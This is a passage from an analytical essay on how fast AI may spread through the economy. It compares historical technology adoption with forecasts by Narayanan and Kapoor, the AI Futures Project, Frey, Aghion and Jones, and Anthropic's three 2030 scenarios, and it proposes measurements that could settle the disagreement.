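The higher an occupation's turnover, the faster a fall in hiring reduces employment. Suppose that 15 percent of the people in an occupation leave each year and employers normally replace them all. If hiring drops by 30 percent, employment falls by 4.5 percent in a year. With 40 percent turnover, the highest rate among telephone operators, the same drop in hiring reduces employment by 12 percent.

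A forecaster should look next at new firms, tracking both their staffing relative to revenue and how long they take to make their first hire.

If firms began to spend more on retraining and new procedures for each dollar they spent on AI, that would be a better sign that they were rebuilding around it than a rise in AI spending alone. Private American investment in AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to figures that Esposito and Zhang cite. But factories also added capital rapidly in the 1910s, with almost no growth in TFP.

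Esposito and Zhang propose a more ambitious measure: the paid hours in new activities divided by the paid hours that automation displaces. A ratio above 1 would mean that new work more than replaces the old. The measure is not yet a reliable guide, because their nearest historical equivalent, for 1990 to 2018, is 1.09 if occupations count as losing work whenever they grow more slowly than total employment, but 2.92 if only absolute losses count.

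Any of these flows can be misleading during a recession, as the horse's brief comeback was in the 1930s. Employers hire fewer beginners in most recessions, whether or not there is new technology. If hiring kept falling through an economic recovery, and fell more in exposed occupations than in others at the same firms, the decline would be much harder to attribute to the recession.

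## Whether AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

If firms reorganise around AI as slowly as they did around computers, it will take until at least the mid-2030s for half of them to do so. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think history is a good guide. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and soon become capable enough to overcome the usual obstacles to adoption.

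The historical cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of work that depends on institutions, buildings or machinery, but are a weaker guide to work that AI can both do and check on a computer.

### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations, laws and habits change around them. Better models mainly speed up the first stage, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the economic effects would be slow even if AI research became arbitrarily fast.

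Safety is one limit on how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in testing but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it could partly copy the doctor's diagnosis. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration add legal limits.

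AI also spreads more slowly because much of what a firm knows is not written down, so developers have to learn about each industry, and sometimes each firm, separately. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers needed data from real roads and could not safely collect it with thousands of cars that still drove badly.

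The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. It cites one survey in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. These doctors and legal professionals did not have to wait for a hospital or law firm to install anything.

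The surveys are good evidence of fast adoption, but not of restructuring. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still sees the same patients in the same hospital. Bold users of a technology can force others to change only if they can take the others' business. Farmers who bought tractors could take over their neighbours' land, but a hospital cannot easily take over another hospital's patients. Other institutions can also limit the gains, since a lawyer who drafts twice as fast still has to wait for the same court.

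The AI Futures Project argues more convincingly that self-driving cars have taken two decades because past AI learned inefficiently. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and future AI may learn faster than past AI did. Regulators would still need time to find out whether the cars were safe.

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median date for full automation of labour was 2116, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The 69-year gap has a precedent in telephony, where the last manual Bell exchange closed 86 years after the first public automatic one opened. But changing the wording of such questions can move the answers by ten to fifteen years, and the survey predates today's AI agents.

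In CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI limitations*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel blames slow progress mainly on a different problem, that models cannot learn on the job as a new employee does. If he is right, AI is not yet good enough for many jobs, and firms are sensible to wait. AEI, a think tank, makes a similar point using Gross's history of the tractor. It places AI in a "Wheat Belt stage", when the technology suits only a few kinds of work. If so, adoption could speed up suddenly, as it did in the Corn Belt after the Farmall tractor appeared.

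### Software that improves after purchase

AI runs on computers that most office workers already have, so an employer can give everyone access on the same day. It therefore avoids a serious obstacle that delayed tractors and electric motors, which had to replace horses and steam engines that still worked. But the cotton picker and the computer also had little old equipment to replace, and they still took 12 and 14 years, respectively, to go from a usable product to a large effect.

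Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that access is not the same as use. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. International differences in computer use support their point. American and European firms could buy much the same computers in the 1990s, but American productivity has grown much faster since then. Brookings (2026) reports that a lot of research links this difference to faster American adoption of computers and software.

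A more important difference is that AI improves after a firm has bought it. A farmer with a Fordson could not use a tractor to cultivate corn until he bought a different model. A firm that subscribed to a chatbot in 2023 could have agents by 2026 without replacing any equipment. The tractors in use took ten years or more to catch up with the ones farmers were buying, whereas AI subscribers can all switch to a new model at about the same time. Slow improvement delayed the spread of the technology in all five historical cases, so this is a strong reason to expect AI to spread faster.

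Rapid improvement can also delay adoption. A firm may prefer to wait if it could spend two years designing procedures around a model's weaknesses and then find that the next model doesn't have those weaknesses. Office workers faced a milder version of this problem when they had to learn new software every few years.

### AI as its own complement

AI can do some of the complementary work needed to put it to use, whereas an electric motor could not design the factory around it. AI can write the code that connects two systems, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions about them.

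Fitting a general technology to a particular business is expensive. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports that 80 percent of the computer vision (image interpretation) tasks studied could technically be automated, but only 23 percent, weighted by pay, were worth automating after the cost of customisation. A language model can handle many tasks from written instructions and write much of the custom code itself, so uses that were too small to justify a software project could now be worth automating.

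AI can do less to speed up the parts of a reorganisation that depend on agreement. Suppose a firm needs two years to build software and then three to negotiate new responsibilities, retrain staff and try out procedures. Even if AI builds the software instantly, the firm still needs three years. The Bell System needed two to three years to prepare an exchange but 59 years to convert them all, so faster preparation would have helped only a little.

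New firms can avoid much of this negotiation, but they need time to grow. If the ratio of a new firm's sales to its rivals' combined sales rises by 50 percent a year, the firm takes about 11 years to go from 1 percent of the market to 50 percent. If many new firms start with 10 percent between them and grow at the same rate relative to the rest of the market, they reach 50 percent in a little over 5 years.

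This route should be quickest in software and online services. It will be slower in banking or medicine, where a new firm needs licences and customers' trust. Established firms can also restructure themselves, as AT&T did.

### The arithmetic of one slow step

If AI removes 80 percent of the time a process takes and the rest is unchanged, a 100-day process takes 20 days and runs five times as fast. More generally,

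speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

where p is the share of time spent on the steps that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster it makes them. If AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster instead of instant, the process runs only about 3.6 times as fast.

| Time removed (%) | Days left out of 100 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2 times |
| 80 | 20 | 5 times |
| 90 | 10 | 10 times |
| 99 | 1 | 100 times |

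If a process takes 100 days, cutting it to 50 doubles its speed, but later cutting it from ten days to one makes it ten times faster. A long period of small gains can therefore come just before a very large one, as cotton planters found when herbicides removed the last big need for hand labour.

Frey thinks checking AI's output is the slow step in using it, and that earlier computers largely avoided this step. A spreadsheet could pass on a wrong number and a search engine could return useless pages, but neither made up its output. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the task, as Esposito and Zhang assume, a worker who only checks can get through at most five times as much work, however fast the AI is.

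Frey adds that agents make errors more damaging, because an agent can move money or delete a database. He also warns that firms that hire fewer juniors will later have fewer people who know enough to check AI's work. He proposes better verification, including audit trails and clear standards of care. A federal judge in Texas, for example, requires lawyers to certify that they have used traditional legal research to check any AI-drafted text. Courts, insurers and professional bodies will take longer to develop such rules than companies take to release new models.

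The best reply to Frey's argument is that checking can also get faster. If a model becomes reliable enough for an accountant to check only one document in ten, checking falls from 20 percent of the original time to 2 percent, and the maximum speedup rises from 5 times to 50. That works only where the firm can tolerate an occasional mistake. Frey's argument is likely to hold for much longer in law and medicine, where one missed error can do serious harm, than for code that software can test.

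### From one process to the whole economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones extended this reasoning to economic growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 working paper. In their model, the economy needs many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. As machines make some tasks cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on the others, and growth increasingly depends on how fast those tasks improve.

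In a simple version with labour as the only other input, the most that output per worker can rise is

maximum rise = 1 / (1 − m)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here m is the share of spending that originally went to tasks AI has made free, and σ (the elasticity of substitution) measures how easily people can replace one task with another. If σ is 0, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, and making 80 percent of tasks free raises output fivefold, as in the single process. If σ is 0.5, output can rise up to 25-fold, because people can partly replace expensive tasks with cheap ones. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

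Estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1, so economists can't yet say how tight this limit is. They also can't infer from a high limit how quickly the economy will approach it.

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle considers the same issue from the demand side. She notes that electricity generation is only about 2 percent of British GDP and printing 0.5 percent, although the economy could not do without either. Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the working time needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way, while growth comes from problems people still want solved. She thinks more of the value will come from human relationships.

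Her argument is more convincing about how long AI will drive growth than about how soon that growth will start. Halving the price of something that takes 10 percent of spending saves people 5 percent of their spending, but once its share has fallen to 0.1 percent, halving the price again saves only 0.05 percent. Even so, a technology can cause a large surge in growth before its share of spending becomes small, as electricity did.

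Demand also helps determine what happens to jobs. People did not eat much more as farming became more productive, so fewer farmers could feed everyone. In radiology, however, jobs have so far grown as AI has spread. Prospect reported in June 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. It also had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. Patients may want more scans, or radiologists may have other tasks that AI cannot do.

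### If machines take over the remaining tasks

In the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, machines can take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year without growth speeding up. This is roughly how they explain why growth stayed fairly steady through two centuries of automation. If machines take over every task, the supply of workers no longer limits growth, because machines can build more machines on their own.

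Suppose an economy without workers invests a fifth of its output, and its machines lose 5 percent of their value each year. If $100 of machines produces $50 of output a year, the economy spends $10 on machines. Half of that replaces wear and the other half adds to the stock, so the economy grows by 5 percent. If better technology raises the output of the same machines to $100, growth is 15 percent, and at $200 it is 35 percent. An economy that still needs workers cannot keep growing this way for long, because it soon has nobody to run the extra machines.

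Growth could be faster still if AI also did the research. In 2021, Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of advanced AI, described a loop in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he saw a more than 30 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30 percent by 2100.

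The loop keeps accelerating only if each round of gains is bigger than the last. This requires r, the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually rises when research input rises by 1 percent, to be above 1. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a value of 0.35 for the whole economy. At that value, doubling research input raises the stock of ideas by 27 percent. If this raises research input by 27 percent, the next round adds about 9 percent and the one after that 3 percent. Compounded, the total gain levels off at about 45 percent.

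AI research might have a higher r than the economy as a whole, since a software experiment can take hours and a drug trial takes years. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves it to future research to measure the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback included. No historical case settles the question, because tractors and motors did not do research. Computers came closest to doing so, and the productivity surge that followed them faded after about ten years.

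Physical production is another obstacle. A comment on the *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* argues that a rapid increase in robots would cause new shortages in the supply chains for making them. The Bell System had a similar shortage of copper in wartime. The AI Futures Project accepts that building robots and refitting factories is harder than spreading software, but thinks advanced AI could help with both.

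AI could also advance quickly inside laboratories without reaching other firms. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Researchers at leading laboratories took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. The laboratory researchers know more about the newest systems, but they also chose to work at companies that are betting on rapid progress.

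### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues, working at Anthropic, modelled three paths for the American economy from mid-2026 to the start of 2030. They give no probabilities.

| Assumption or result for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect (%) | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Share of that work for which people use AI (%) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Share of all work done with AI (%) | 4 | 12 | 30 |
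| Productivity gain on that work (%) | 35 | 57 | 123 |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker (%) | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output growth (% a year) | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Output compared with no AI (%) | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| Unemployment (%) | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

All three scenarios start with AI in use for 10 percent of the work it can affect, and assume that this share follows an S-curve. The 2030 figures imply that going from 10 to 90 percent would take about 19, 9 and 6 years. Even in the modest scenario, AI therefore spreads faster than tractors or electric motors did, and nearly as fast as the cotton picker, which took 16 years. In the extreme scenario, it spreads about as fast as hybrid corn did. These times are for the share of work done with AI, which usually grows more slowly than the number of users.

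The speed of diffusion matters as much as capability in this model. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it for only 20 percent of the work it could affect, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) by 2030 would fall from about 14 percent to 5, by a rough version of the model's formula. An earlier Anthropic estimate, reported by TIME, suggested that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if they spread fully in ten years. If the same total gain took thirty years, it would add only 0.6 points a year.

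The scenarios are useful for comparing assumptions, but they are not evidence that AI will spread quickly, because Korinek and colleagues chose the rates of diffusion. Their model also assumes that firms gain from AI as soon as they use it for a task. The full gains from computers took five to seven years to appear, and a similar delay with AI would push much of the extreme scenario's growth beyond 2030.

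Other assumptions make the estimates too low. The model assumes no advances in robotics and no increase in automation from better research. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, so the model cannot produce the acceleration that Davidson describes.

According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (2026), economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about which end of its range of scenarios was less realistic. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that were already visible. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, expects AI to spread faster than electricity but notes that American growth has rarely been far from 2 percent a year. That record is a good reason to doubt growth of 15 percent in 2030, but it is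 weaker evidence about an economy in which machines can do every task, since no such economy has existed.

### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

The share of work done with AI is the most direct test of the scenarios. Korinek and colleagues estimate that it was about 1.4 percent in mid-2026. On the curves they assume, it should reach roughly 2.2, 3.9 or 7.5 percent by January 2028, depending on the scenario. The starting figure combines records of how people use Claude with a survey of firms and could easily be wrong by a percentage point, but repeating the same measurement would still show how fast the share was growing.

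Researchers could test Frey's argument by measuring how long people take to check the same kinds of work with each new model. If checking took as long in 2028 as in 2026 despite much better models, the bottleneck he describes would seem likely to last. Researchers would also need to count the time spent correcting mistakes found later, because otherwise careless checking would look like progress.

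Researchers could test whether AI speeds up its own installation by measuring how long firms take, after their first serious use of AI, to remove steps from their work or change who does what. If most took about two years, far less than with computers, the historical lags would be too long to apply to AI. The comparison should include late adopters as well as well-managed early ones.

It is harder to test whether AI can keep improving without wide use in the economy. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this question as a central difference between Narayanan and Kapoor's account and *AI 2027*. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, superintelligent AI emerges largely inside a laboratory. Laboratories can test a model's coding and mathematics themselves, but they cannot so easily test whether it can run a sales team for a year. If models trained mainly on coding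 and mathematics also became good at such work, Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow progress would be much weaker.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic's estimate for August 2026 is 26 percent, about half that threshold, if work that Claude led counts as automated. A faster rise in what models can do, with the same computing power and staff, would be better evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.
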